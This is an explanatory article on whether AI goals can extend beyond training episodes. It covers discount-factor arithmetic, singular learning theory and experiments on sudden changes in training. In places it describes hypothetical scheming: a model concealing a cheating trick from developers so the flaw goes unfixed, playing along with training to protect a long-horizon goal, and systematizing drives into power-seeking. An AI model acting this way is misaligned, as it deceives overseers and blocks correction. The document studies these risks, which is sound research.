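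Whether training penalises the broader goal depends on whether episodes affect one another. Some developers reward a model, in a separate episode, for honestly reporting how it did an earlier task. If the model cheated and its goal covers all its copies, it may conceal the trick to keep developers from fixing the flaw, and lose reward for dishonesty. A copy working on a shared codebase might likewise lose reward by neglecting its own subtask to help with another copy's. But the post argues that current training mostly keeps episodes apart. If so, the short-term loss of reward that Wheaton relies on could be close to zero, and the broader goal could survive without any concealment.

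The two goals have so much in common that a small change to the parameters, perhaps just one that alters what the model counts as "me", might turn one into the other. A quick shift is therefore possible, but slow drift is also easy, because a slight movement towards the broader goal barely changes any action within one episode and so gives the model little reason to resist it. The post also suggests that the change could happen after training, partly through notes that one copy leaves for later ones.

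Considering only near-future AIs that seek reward, the post gives tentative, subjective probabilities of 55 per cent to the narrow goal, 25 per cent to a broader goal that the model protects by behaving well in training, and 20 per cent to a broader goal without such protection. Caring about more copies does not in itself lengthen the horizon, and neither does the last step that Scher imagined.

### Reflection on a tangle of drives

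Carlsmith thinks that for much of training a model may have a mess of habits and competing impulses rather than a definite goal, and only later settle into pursuing something explicit. The coin agent might begin with vague tendencies to like coins and approach them. When it reflects on these, it may decide that it really wants the most coins over all time. Carlsmith finds a step of this kind in 2023 arguments by Nate Soares and Holden Karnofsky.

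Richard Ngo describes the mechanism in more detail in *Value systematization*. He defines value systematization as learning to represent existing values as special cases of simpler values with a broader scope. Utilitarians, for example, start with roughly the same moral intuitions as other people and come to care mainly about maximising welfare. Someone who liked winning games as a child may come to want achievements on a large scale. Ngo worries that an AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might systematise these into the goal of gaining power over the world.

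In this process, simplicity favours one broad value, while what Ngo calls conservatism favours keeping the values one already has. People balance the two differently, and few feel any need to systematise their taste in food. Ngo expects early AIs with general human-level abilities to be more conservative than people, because artificial networks have fewer limits on size and data and so can hold more complicated values.

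Carlsmith is also cautious about the human comparison, because many people do difficult mental work without this kind of reflection, and many who do reflect still choose short-term goals. If all the AI's drives concern things within the episode, making them consistent won't necessarily produce a goal that extends beyond the episode.

Training can also make values narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. His example is an AI that wants resources and then trains in environments where money is the only resource. Wanting money earns the same reward, and if that is a simpler goal, the wider one may disappear. The same could happen to an AI that behaves well only to serve a distant goal. If the distant goal rarely changes what the AI does, caring about good behaviour directly may be simpler. So the simplicity bias that helps an unlimited goal form may later help remove it.

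Ngo calls systematization "grokking values", after the sudden improvement on new data that some networks show long after they have fitted their training data. Yet he describes deceptive alignment as a process that could be fairly continuous. Both descriptions can be true, because the model's representation of good behaviour may hardly change while good behaviour becomes a means to something else. Ngo therefore doubts that how far a model's parameters move is a good measure of how much its values change.

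A model could reach a new view of its goals without a parameter update, by reflecting on them while working through an unfamiliar situation. Similarly, a politician might think seriously about what to do with power only after winning an election. Later training might build the model's conclusion into its parameters. Until it does, the same checkpoint could have a short horizon at the start of a long run and an unlimited one by the end. Testers comparing checkpoints would miss the change unless they let each one reason for long enough. Without later training, notes or some other form of memory, the new goal might disappear when the run ends.

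Nobody has a good estimate of how often a long horizon arises without being rewarded. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to an account of how training selects motives, acknowledges that the account leaves out reflection, which "might be the dominant cause" of what AIs want. It predicts that motives will keep changing after deployment as AIs gain better memory and communicate more with each other, though it notes that current systems tend to stop working well over very long texts.

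Imitation can produce an even quicker change within a run. In an example from *Non-myopia stories*, a language model imitating a particular business leader also imitates that person's long-term plans. The post speculates that a model fine-tuned on short tasks might start imitating such a person without being prompted to. The next prompt could end the imitation just as quickly, so it is doubtful whether the model's own objective has changed.

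### Selection by an outer loop

Gradient descent is sometimes only the inner part of training. In meta-learning, an outer loop compares several learners or training settings and keeps what works best. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether this outer loop could produce far-sighted behaviour in learners that were supposed to be myopic.

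In the take-or-give game described earlier, basic policy-gradient training almost never taught agents to cooperate by giving. The researchers then added population-based training, which periodically replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, agents often learned to cooperate, and more frequent replacement made this more likely.

A second test used a prediction task instead of a game. A program predicted two random numbers that average zero, so its best prediction for each was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other was no longer random at the next step. Doing this added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step and made the next prediction easier. Ordinary gradient descent again did not produce this behavior, but the outer loop again led some learners to adopt it.

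This is partly because the outer loop evaluates results over a longer period. But the effect appeared even when the loop was applied after every step. Krueger and colleagues suspect that the loop, like Q-learning, attributes to cooperation a benefit that came from cooperating on the previous step. In their paper, three of the five Q-learning agents kept cooperating, one more than in the results Carlsmith reprints.

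An outer loop can change a learner all at once because it doesn't have to follow the local slope. *Non-myopia stories* describes a hypothetical population of 100 stamp collectors. Gradient descent updates their parameters every 10 days, and every 50 days the outer loop copies the best 50 over the worst 50. Suppose one collector happens to invest in future stamps, and it and its copies always rank above the rest. If gradient descent doesn't remove the trait between rounds, the number of such collectors doubles each round, reaching 64 after six rounds, and then reaches 100 in the seventh. The population takes 350 days to change, but each overwritten collector changes in a single step.

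These experiments are limited evidence about objectives because the agent in the game had only one adjustable parameter, which set how often it defected, so it had nowhere to store a goal. Selection among whole agents can also lengthen the episode itself, as noted earlier, so this outer loop explains a horizon as long as the period over which it selects, but not an unlimited one. *Non-myopia stories* suggests that engineers who adjust training settings and keep the best models also act as a weak outer loop, although it is unclear whether they compare enough models to matter.

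The researchers also simulated a news recommender that could raise its accuracy by changing which users stayed and what interested them. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate and made the users change faster. Among equally accurate recommenders, it increased these changes only above 60 per cent accuracy and slightly reduced them below that. This suggests the side effect appears only once a system is fairly capable, but averages over many runs cannot show whether any one recommender changed suddenly.

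Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that a learner's investment benefits whichever learner comes next. In the simple tests, this reduced far-sighted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, except in some small populations with very frequent replacement, where agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Rotation did not work well for the news recommender.

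### Long episodes and long-range judgements

Developers who want an AI to do long tasks may lengthen its episodes. Carlsmith finds that the basic argument against beyond-episode goals applies to month-long episodes just as it does to five-minute ones. Training still exerts no direct pressure on the model to care about anything after the episode ends, and it penalises a model that gives up reward during the month for a later gain.

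Carlsmith thinks long episodes make a model somewhat more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode. To act on a distant goal, a model may also need things like habits of attention and a sense of how events unfold over months. Month-long episodes would build these gradually and lengthen the model's planning horizon, so less would have to change if its objective later lost its time limit. Carlsmith also has a hazy intuition, which he can't justify, that a model that cares about the next year is more likely to come to care about the indefinite future than one that cares about the next five minutes.

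Training on year-long episodes is slow, so a developer that wants an AI to raise next year's profit may reward actions that look likely to raise it, instead of waiting to measure the profit. *Non-myopia stories* gives the example of an AI that adds features to a program. A person scores each feature by guessing how many users it will attract. The AI learns to forecast the number of users itself and chooses features accordingly, even though each episode ends with the score. By Carlsmith's definition, attracting those users is still a beyond-episode goal.

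The AI might instead learn to impress the judge who scores it. But Carlsmith argues that if the judge is accurate and hard to manipulate, an AI that pursues profit directly may score just as well, without wasting effort on thinking about the judge. The AI's horizon could also lengthen in small steps here, because each slightly longer forecast brings its choices closer to what the judge rewards. Wheaton's barrier therefore need not arise, and the horizon would probably keep lengthening until it matched the judge's.

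An AI's time horizon might extend beyond the period on which it is judged. A judge who estimates a company's success over three years may be unable to tell an AI that cares about those three years from one that cares about all time, because both propose the same actions. The judge also can't easily see whether the AI's plans will cause harm that the estimate leaves out. Carlsmith thinks this imprecision raises the risk of accidentally instilling a goal that leads to scheming.

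There are commercial reasons to train AIs this way, but Carlsmith doubts that all long-range work requires it. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year and don't know how. An AI whose only objective is your approval of its next suggestion could still guide you to that long-term goal, provided that you can recognise a good step and the AI cannot take control of the approval.

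## Why a gradual change in an objective can produce a sudden change in behaviour

DavidW expected models to be slow to learn to consider their own future updates. He reasoned that each update should change a model's behaviour only slightly, so a model would gain little by thinking about the next one. A commenter doubted this, suspecting that small changes in goals could lead to large changes in behaviour. DavidW replied that what matters is the effect a model expects an update to have. He thought these expectations would vary more smoothly than the actual effects, because gradients are hard to predict.

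His reply concerns what a model would spend effort thinking about. It leaves open how much a small change in an objective can change behaviour. For time horizons, simple arithmetic helps answer that question.

### A choice that flips

Suppose the coin agent can take 1 coin now or wait 100 steps for 10 coins. With a discount factor of γ, the 10 coins are worth 10γ^100 now, so waiting is better when

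10γ^100 > 1

The later coins become worth more than the single coin once γ passes about 0.977. They are worth 0.98 at γ = 0.977 and 1.08 at γ = 0.978, while the single coin is worth 1. An agent that always takes the option it values more will therefore take the single coin every time at γ = 0.977 and wait every time at γ = 0.978. An increase of only about a tenth in the value of the later coins reverses its behaviour.

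The agent's choice changes only when γ crosses the threshold. γ could rise from 0 to 0.977 without the agent ever waiting, and from 0.978 to 1 without any further change in its choice. Someone who watched only this choice would see one abrupt shift, even though the horizon was growing throughout.

The threshold depends on the delay. If the 10 coins arrive after 10 steps, the agent starts to wait at a γ of about 0.794, and if they arrive after 1,000 steps, at about 0.9977. Measured as 1/(1−γ), the horizon at which it starts to wait is about 5 steps for a delay of 10 steps, 44 for a delay of 100 and 435 for a delay of 1,000. An agent whose γ rises slowly therefore starts to wait for shorter delays first and longer ones later. Over a large set of choices with varied delays, the proportion in which it waits would rise gradually.

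Playing along with training to protect a goal is more like a single choice. If γ gradually rose to the threshold of about 0.99993 calculated earlier, the agent would adopt the whole strategy at once, and the only visible sign might be a better score.

### Agents that choose partly at random

Neural networks often produce a probability for each possible action, and the system then picks an action at random according to those probabilities. A common way to model such an agent is a logistic function of the difference in value:

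P(wait) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(10γ^100 − 1)))

Here β measures how strongly the difference affects the choice. At β = 0 the agent is equally likely to choose either option, and when β is very large it almost always takes the better one. The table shows the chance of waiting at two values of γ. The last column shows the share of training during which the middle 80 per cent of the rise in P occurs, assuming that γ rises at a constant rate from 0.9 to 0.999 during training.

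| β | Chance of waiting at γ = 0.97 | Chance of waiting at γ = 0.98 | Share of training taken by most of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 58% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 96% | 4.4% |
| 100 | almost 0% | almost 100% | 0.4% |

With a cut-off of 5 per cent of training, the agent with β = 10 shifts abruptly and the agent with β = 1 drifts, even though γ changes in the same way in both. Raising the stakes has the same effect as raising β. If the choice were between 10 coins and 100, an agent with β = 1 would switch as sharply as the agent with β = 10 does here. A single agent could therefore change suddenly when the stakes are high and gradually when they are low.

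The chance of waiting passes one half at the same γ for every β. This crossing point depends on the agent's objective, but the steepness of the curve also depends on how randomly the agent chooses. A tester who records only the agent's most likely choice will see a flip at any β. This is one of several ways that scoring can create an apparent jump.

DavidW's premise is right in the sense that a network's output probabilities normally change continuously with its parameters, so a small enough update changes them only slightly. But near the threshold, raising γ by 0.001 increases the chance of waiting by about 2.6 percentage points when β is 1 and about 25 points when β is 10, so the commenter's suspicion is right for the agent with β = 10.

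Randomness in the agent's choices also affects whether training can correct a horizon that is too long. Suppose the episode lasts 50 steps, so that taking the coin scores 1 and waiting scores 0. If the agent always picks the option it values more, its score is 1 at every γ below the threshold and 0 at every γ above it. The slope is zero on both sides, so training has no gradient to follow, either before or after the agent switches to waiting. If the agent chooses partly at random, its average score falls smoothly as γ rises, so training lowers γ.

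With β = 1, that push is over 4,000 times weaker at γ = 0.9 than at the threshold. Wheaton's claim that a slightly longer horizon immediately reduces reward therefore depends on training including choices with thresholds close to the agent's current γ. If this were the only choice in training, the push would barely hinder the horizon's growth from 10 steps to 20.

### The general result

The coin example is a simple case of a theorem about Markov decision processes. In these models, an agent moves between states, and its action in each state determines its immediate reward and the probabilities of the next state. A policy here is a rule that assigns one action to each state. If there are finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many policies.

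David Blackwell proved in 1962 that in any such problem at least one policy is optimal for every γ close enough to 1, a property now called Blackwell optimality. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines a proof. The value of a fixed policy from a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many points. One policy can overtake another only at one of these points. Because there are finitely many policies and states, there is a last point at which this happens, and whichever policy is best just after it stays best for every larger γ below 1.

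More generally, Feinberg and He (2026) state in *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that the values of γ from 0 up to 1 split into finitely many intervals. The set of optimal policies stays the same within each interval and changes abruptly at each boundary. The value of acting optimally, however, changes continuously with γ. In the coin example, it is 1 until γ reaches the threshold and then rises smoothly, because the two options are worth the same at the threshold. An agent that switches just past the threshold therefore gains almost nothing by its own standards, though the change in its behaviour could make a large difference to anyone who depends on it.

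A choice can also switch back as γ rises. Suppose the coin agent can pay 4 coins to dig a pit that yields 13 coins ten steps later, but must pay 10 coins to fill it in after twenty steps. The pit is worth

−4 + 13γ^10 − 10γ^20

which is positive only when γ is between about 0.933 and 0.978. A short-sighted agent refuses because of the digging, and a far-sighted one because of the filling-in. A tester who saw only the refusal could not tell a horizon of 10 steps from one of 1,000.

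Blackwell's theorem also implies that once the horizon is long enough, behaviour no longer reveals its length. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that every finite problem has a Blackwell discount factor, above which any policy that is optimal for the agent's γ is also optimal for every γ closer to 1. Past that point, a best-choice agent's horizon could grow a thousandfold without giving it any reason to act differently. In the choice between 1 coin and 10, this happens at a horizon of only 44 steps. An agent that passes such a test may therefore have a modest horizon or an unlimited one.

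Some environments have no thresholds. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis that calls these jumps "optimal policy shifts", points out that in certain environments greedy policies are optimal for any rewards and any value of γ. An agent trained only in such environments could acquire any time horizon, and its behaviour would not reveal that horizon until it first had to choose between immediate and later rewards.

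The jumps also depend on the agent having a limited set of actions. Suppose instead that the agent can divide one unit of resources in any proportion between now and 100 steps later, and that the benefit at each date is the logarithm of the amount. The best share to save is then γ^100/(1 + γ^100), which rises smoothly from 4.5 per cent at γ = 0.97 to 11.7 per cent at 0.98 and 26.8 per cent at 0.99. An AI system deciding how much effort to put into a distant goal might change its behaviour gradually in this way, but one deciding whether to copy itself to another computer would not.

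### The scale on which the horizon grows

When γ rises steadily from 0.9 to 0.999, most of the growth in the horizon 1/(1−γ) comes at the end. If the horizon grew steadily from 10 to 1,000, γ would rise mostly at the beginning, reaching 0.99 after one eleventh of the time.

A network might not store the discount factor γ or the horizon directly. Networks often store a number between 0 and 1 as an unrestricted number z and convert it with the logistic function, so that γ = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is then 1 + e^z. Adding about 0.7 to z roughly doubles a long horizon, so a steady increase in z would make the horizon grow exponentially.

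The choice between 1 coin and 10 doesn't depend on whether an observer plots γ, the horizon or z. If γ starts at 0.9 and rises by 0.001 a step, a best-choice agent starts waiting between steps 77 and 78. Two observers could therefore disagree about whether the objective changed abruptly but agree about exactly when the behaviour did.

### Why planning might lengthen smoothly

There is at least one good reason to expect an agent to become more far-sighted gradually. An agent that plans with a poor model of its world can do better by looking less far ahead, and the best distance grows as the model improves. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* by separating two discount factors. They fixed the one used to measure how well a policy really did at 0.99, and varied γ, the one the planner used.

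In 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and two actions, the planner estimated how each problem worked from between 5 and 50 short recordings of random behaviour. On average, the best planning γ rose with the number of recordings but stayed well below 0.99. In a separate test, a planner sampled possible futures, and the best search depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

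Jiang and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting, or fitting accidents of the data. When γ is 0 and there are no ties, the only policy that can be optimal for given rewards is the one that always takes the largest immediate reward. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on how the environment works. In problems of the size they tested, the number of potentially optimal policies typically reaches at least 256 out of 1,024. A planner with little data may then choose a policy that fits the errors in its model.

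They also prove an upper limit on the loss from planning this way. Written in terms of horizons, and in units of the largest possible reward, it is

(H − h) + 2Ch²

where H is the true horizon, h is the planning horizon, and C shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number n of observations of each action grows. The first term is the cost of looking too short a way ahead, and the second is the cost of trusting a faulty model too far. If we ignore the slow growth of C with the number of possible policies, the limit is lowest at h = 1/(4C). The best planning horizon by this measure is then proportional to √n, so four times as much data doubles it, until it reaches H.

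Later work on learned models of environments shows the same trade-off. In *HaM-World* (2026), a planner did best on all four test tasks when it looked between 6 and 14 steps ahead. At 20 steps, it did 8.8 to 85.8 per cent worse on three of them than at its usual setting of 6. But better prediction does not always improve long-range planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three checkpoints on one navigation task, and the one that predicted the next step best was the worst long-range planner. The checkpoints also differed in how much past information they used, so accuracy may not have caused the difference in planning.

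Jiang and colleagues never changed what counted as success in their experiments, so their results are a reason to expect the planning horizon, but not the objective horizon, to lengthen smoothly during training. An observer could easily mistake one change for the other, because an agent whose planning γ gradually rose past 0.977 would suddenly start waiting for the 10 coins even if it had always cared about them.

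### Whether a network has a discount factor

All these calculations use a single γ for every choice the agent makes. Engineers do train systems with a single γ like this. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses Blackwell's idea to show that, with a finite set of policies and tasks of limited length, the best policy under a γ close enough to 1 is also best without discounting. But the trained network need not contain anything that corresponds to that γ.

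Nobody knows whether large trained networks have an internal quantity that works like γ. Researchers can fit a discount rate to a language model's answers, but many unrelated habits could produce the same answers. If a network has a single such quantity, a slow rise in it should flip choices in the order of their thresholds, the 10-step delay first and the 1,000-step delay much later. If it has only separate habits, training could make it patient about coins while leaving it impatient about everything else.

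## Experiments on sudden changes during training

Nobody seems to have tracked the time horizon of a system's objectives through training, but researchers have tracked other properties, such as where an agent heads, how it reasons and whether it keeps a promise. The result closest to a jump in an objective comes from a small reinforcement-learning experiment. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) predicted from theory that agents would pass through qualitatively different policies in sudden stages, then observed these stages in agents trained to find cheese in a grid.

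### Trading reward against complexity

The prediction extends singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. It uses two quantities, regret and complexity.

A policy's regret, written G, is the best possible average reward minus the average reward the policy earns. If the best possible coin agent averages 10 coins per episode and another averages 7, the second agent's regret is 3.

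The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how complex a solution is by how precisely training has to set the parameters. Each solution is surrounded by a region of parameter settings whose regret exceeds the solution's by less than some tolerance. As the tolerance shrinks, the region's volume shrinks roughly in proportion to the tolerance raised to the power λ. Making the tolerance 100 times tighter leaves a tenth of the volume if λ is ½ and one ten-billionth if λ is 5. A solution with a low λ is therefore simple, in the sense that its parameters can be set imprecisely without raising regret much.

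The theory describes an idealised learner that does not take small steps. This learner starts with some weight on every parameter setting, and each recorded episode shifts weight away from the settings with higher regret. After n episodes, the weight on the region around a solution is roughly e^(−F), where

F = nG + λ log n

and log is the natural logarithm. F is the free energy, a term from physics, and the learner puts most weight where F is lowest.

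The regret term grows in proportion to n, and the complexity term much more slowly. With little data, a simple policy can therefore beat a more complicated one that earns more. Let δG be the amount by which the simple policy's regret exceeds the better policy's, and δλ the amount by which the better policy is more complex. Then

F(simple) − F(better) = n·δG − δλ·log n

This difference is zero at a critical data size n*, which satisfies

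n*/log n* = δλ/δG

If δλ is 10 and δG is 0.01, their ratio is 1,000 and n* is about 9,100 episodes. At 8,000 episodes, the odds in favour of the better policy are roughly 1 to 19,000. At 10,000 episodes, with 25% more data and both policies unchanged, the odds are about 2,700 to 1.

The switch is sharper when the gap in complexity is larger. In this example, the better policy's share of the weight on the two policies rises from 10 to 90 per cent over about 490 episodes, or 5 per cent of n*. If δλ and δG were both ten times larger, n* would be the same but the rise would take only 0.5 per cent of it. If both were ten times smaller, the rise would take 54 per cent of n*, which is drift by any reasonable cut-off. The theory therefore predicts abrupt changes only between solutions that differ greatly in complexity.

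The formula leaves out terms that grow more slowly than log n, including the effect of the learner's starting weights. If those weights favour the simple policy by a factor of a thousand, the switch in the example comes at about 9,900 episodes instead of 9,100. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that changing the starting weights can delay or prevent a switch, and they leave the size of the missing terms to be determined by experiment. Their proof also requires that no episode's reward exceed the best policy's average reward from the same starting point. This holds in a world without chance events if the network can represent the best policy, but chance events could push an episode's reward above that average.

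A larger difference is that gradient descent has to pass through the parameter settings between two regions, while the idealised learner weighs all settings at once and can shift its weight directly from one region to the other. Elliott and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out how the two processes relate, and they use the theory only as a source of predictions to test. The theory therefore can't resolve Wheaton's doubt that a path of small improvements to a long-horizon goal exists at all.

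### Applying the formula to a longer horizon

The paper does not apply the formula to the time horizon of an objective, but we can do so with the coin agent. If "coins in this episode" and "coins over all time" earn the same reward, δG is zero and there is no critical data size at which the preference switches. The odds in favour of the simpler goal grow steadily from the start, as n to the power δλ. With a complexity gap of 1, they are 1,000 to 1 after 1,000 episodes and 10,000 to 1 after 10,000.

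If the unlimited goal is simpler, as the arguments from simplicity claim, but earns slightly less reward, the learner would favour it early in training and then switch to the limited goal. The horizon would change abruptly, but it would become shorter rather than longer.

In theory, the horizon can lengthen suddenly as data accumulates only if the long-horizon solution is more complicated and also earns more reward. Deceptive alignment, the case that worries people, might meet both conditions, since it requires extra machinery for understanding training and could use that machinery to earn more reward.

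### Cheese in the corner

The experiment used a simplified version of an environment from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which studies agents that competently pursue the wrong goal. The grid is 13 by 13 squares, with walls around the edge and 121 free squares inside. A mouse starts on one free square, and cheese is on another. The mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, multiplied by the discount factor γ for each step of delay.

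The cheese lies on a random square in a fraction α of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. The researchers trained an image-processing network with plain policy gradient and varied α and γ. The world has only 14,520 possible arrangements, so they could calculate the regret exactly. They also defined several phases, or types of policy, in advance and measured how close each checkpoint came to them.

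| Phase | What the mouse does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is |
| 2a | Takes a shortest path to the corner and ignores the cheese |
| 2b | Takes a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if it lies on the way |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese, wherever it is |

A typical agent soon reached phase 1 and stayed there for a long time, then moved to phase 2b and stayed there too before finally reaching phase 3. Regret was roughly constant within each phase and fell sharply between them. In 25 runs with α at 0.6 and γ at 0.98, the estimated complexity averaged 28 in phase 1, 126 in phase 2b and 329 in phase 3. Under the formula, gaps that large would make a switch take well under 1 per cent of the data.

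Across the 23 runs that showed all three phases, complexity was not a linear function of regret, which the researchers checked in case the two measured the same thing. The overall size of the parameters could not substitute for complexity, because it rose steadily throughout training, with no steps at the transitions.

The researchers also trained 14 or 15 agents at each of twelve combinations of α and γ, and the sequence of phases varied. At two combinations, every agent went straight from phase 1 to phase 3, and at a third, some did. A few runs passed through an extra phase in which the mouse behaved perfectly on only one side of the cheese. Late in phase 3, complexity fell gradually although the policy barely changed, which suggests that training was finding simpler ways to produce the same behaviour.

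The recorded time of a transition depends partly on how close a checkpoint must be to a phase to count as being in it. Tightening this cut-off from 0.15 to 0.085 of the maximum distance lengthened the measured interval between phases 1 and 2b by up to 43 per cent, but the stages themselves remained.

The researchers' choice of γ affected when the first large jump came. Their best fit for the number of updates between phases 1 and 2b was

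−180 + 688α + 15.1/(1−γ)

With α at 0.5, this gives about 670 updates when γ is 0.97, 920 when it is 0.98 and 1,670 when it is 0.99. Delay reduces the reward less when γ is larger. Arriving ten steps late reduces it by 26 per cent at 0.97 and by 10 per cent at 0.99. Wandering towards the corner therefore leads to less regret, and the formula gives a later switch when δG is smaller.

A time horizon enters the experiment only through the discount factor γ, which the experimenters set and held fixed throughout each run. The abrupt change was in where the mouse headed. Each episode also contained only one piece of cheese, so the mouse never had to choose between a small reward soon and a larger one later, and its behaviour could not have shown how much it valued future rewards.

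It is also debatable whether the mouse's objective changed. If training had stopped after about 2,000 updates in the run the researchers describe in most detail, the mouse would have gone to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere, which looks like the wrong goal. But in phase 2b the mouse already goes through the cheese when the cheese is up and to the left. Phase 3 could be when it learns to go down and right as well. A gain in skill would then explain the last jump just as well as a change of goal would.

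The researchers also re-estimated complexity using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where agents in phases 2b and 3 do equally well. The transition was still often visible as a spike or a change of slope, although these estimates varied much more from run to run. An internal measurement might therefore detect a change of goal before the agent meets a situation in which the change matters. Each estimate took about five hours on a single graphics card, for a network far smaller than a language model.

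### Goals that outlast the training that produced them

In a related experiment, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) compared goals across many training histories. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, in a small maze. They then trained 96 of the agents on a second target, which for some was the same object again. They tested which of two objects each agent went for, using 276 pairs, many of which included colours or shapes the agent had never seen.

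The preferences were surprisingly orderly, and a single score for each object predicted about 90 per cent of the time which of two objects an agent would favour. Agents also kept valuing features of the first target after the second stage, even when the second target lacked them. If both targets were crosses, an agent valued the new colour much less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

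This supports Wheaton's view that the order of training matters, because a goal an agent learns early can hinder later ones. The same persistence could also be a problem for him, because if an agent acquired a long-horizon goal first, later training on short tasks might not remove it.

Brown and Young could predict the final preferences with a model in which a few hidden quantities change step by step in response to reward, so gradual change is enough to explain their results. But they tested agents only after a stage had finished, so they would have missed a sudden change during a stage.

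### Sudden success and hidden progress

Interest in sudden changes came partly from a discovery in supervised learning, where a network trains on questions with known answers. Power and colleagues found networks that first memorised their training examples while doing no better than chance on new ones, then suddenly got the new ones right after many more passes through the same data. They called this grokking. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, defines it as a network becoming nearly perfect on its training examples and, only much later, nearly perfect on test examples.

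One question in the textbook is what changes during the long plateau between those dates. One way to find out is to track a hidden progress measure, a quantity calculated from the network's internals that changes while test accuracy stays flat. The two traits in the earlier toy model would serve as such measures because they grew throughout the plateau.

Researchers disagree about whether a network's internals change smoothly during training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) cites work by Agarwal, Morcos and Krishnamurthy, who tracked a network's internals during grokking and found that some internal measures also shifted suddenly. The paper takes this to mean that grokking is a reorganisation rather than a gradual refinement. It also reports abrupt internal changes in small language models whose loss curves were smooth.

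These findings may be compatible, because some quantities inside a network can change steadily while others jump. On simple arithmetic tasks, researchers can often work out what rule the finished network uses and then look for parts of that rule in earlier checkpoints. Nobody can yet do this for the time horizon of a network's objectives, so a horizon might appear to jump only because nobody has found the quantity that was changing gradually.

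A smooth curve can also mislead, because it can hide sudden changes. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), an overview of training dynamics, describes a model by Michaud and colleagues in which a network learns many separate skills, the most common first. Each skill could appear suddenly while average performance improved smoothly. An agent might similarly become patient about coins at one point in training and about electricity at another. A test that averaged over many kinds of reward would then show a gradual change.

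Sudden gains can also be temporary. The same overview cites evidence that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, can emerge and later fade as training continues. If the time horizon of a model's objectives behaved the same way, testing only the finished model could miss a long horizon that existed earlier in training.

Singular learning theory also suggests that the data that caused a jump could be hard to identify afterwards. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) predicts from the theory that a training example's influence rises and falls, with peaks at the transitions. Measuring influence on the finished network might therefore miss the examples that mattered most during the change.

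### Plateaus and jumps in reinforcement learning on language models

Researchers have since found the plateau-and-jump pattern in language models trained with reinforcement learning. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained models to write programs and recorded how often a program passed every test. The rate stayed very low for a long time, then surged. This happened with a Qwen3 model on two kinds of problem, one of them a simulation of bouncing balls, and with a larger Nemotron model on a third kind. In one run, performance collapsed when training continued after the surge.

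*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that such jumps occur in a simplified setting where a model trains on short and long tasks together. The model earns reward on a long task only by getting every step right or by a lucky guess. If it gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it gets 100 steps in a row right about three times in 100,000, so it learns almost nothing from the long tasks. But training on the short tasks keeps improving internal features that the model also uses for long tasks, even after it has mastered the short ones. Once it can occasionally complete a longer task, its success rate rises quickly.

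The paper uses "horizon" to mean the length of a task, so the theorem is about what a model can do rather than what it cares about. The theorem is still relevant to Wheaton's argument because, in the paper's setting, training builds the ingredients of a new ability without rewarding the ability itself. This happens because each ingredient is already useful for something else. Carlsmith's month-long episodes might prepare a model for a distant goal in the same way, although the theorem doesn't show that objectives form like this.

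A jump in performance also need not involve a jump in the parameters. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that training of this kind looks from the outside like two stages, in which the model learns basic abilities first and reasoning later. But the survey cites a finding that a single dominant direction of parameter change accounts for nearly all the gain in reasoning, and that this part of the change evolves linearly.

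Some strategies change gradually even in observable behavior. *Parallel-R1* (2025) trained a model to explore several lines of thought in parallel and tracked where in its answers it did so. The average position moved steadily later during training, under a reward that pushed in the same direction throughout. At first the model used parallel thinking to search for a solution, and later mainly to check one. The paper suggests that early exploration became a liability as the model got better at reasoning, because it could introduce mistakes and most of the reward depended on the final answer.

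### A retest of sudden misalignment

Among experiments on language models, those on emergent misalignment come closest to showing a sudden change of values. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues then reported a sharp transition inside the model as this behavior emerged. Others found that a little training on good examples could reverse the effect.

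To retest these claims, Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. They trained only an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the model. Some runs went through risky, safe and risky phases in that order, and others through safe, risky and safe phases.

At intervals during training, the researchers asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another model score the answers for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. A strict cut-off like this can make a gradual decline in scores look more sudden than it is.

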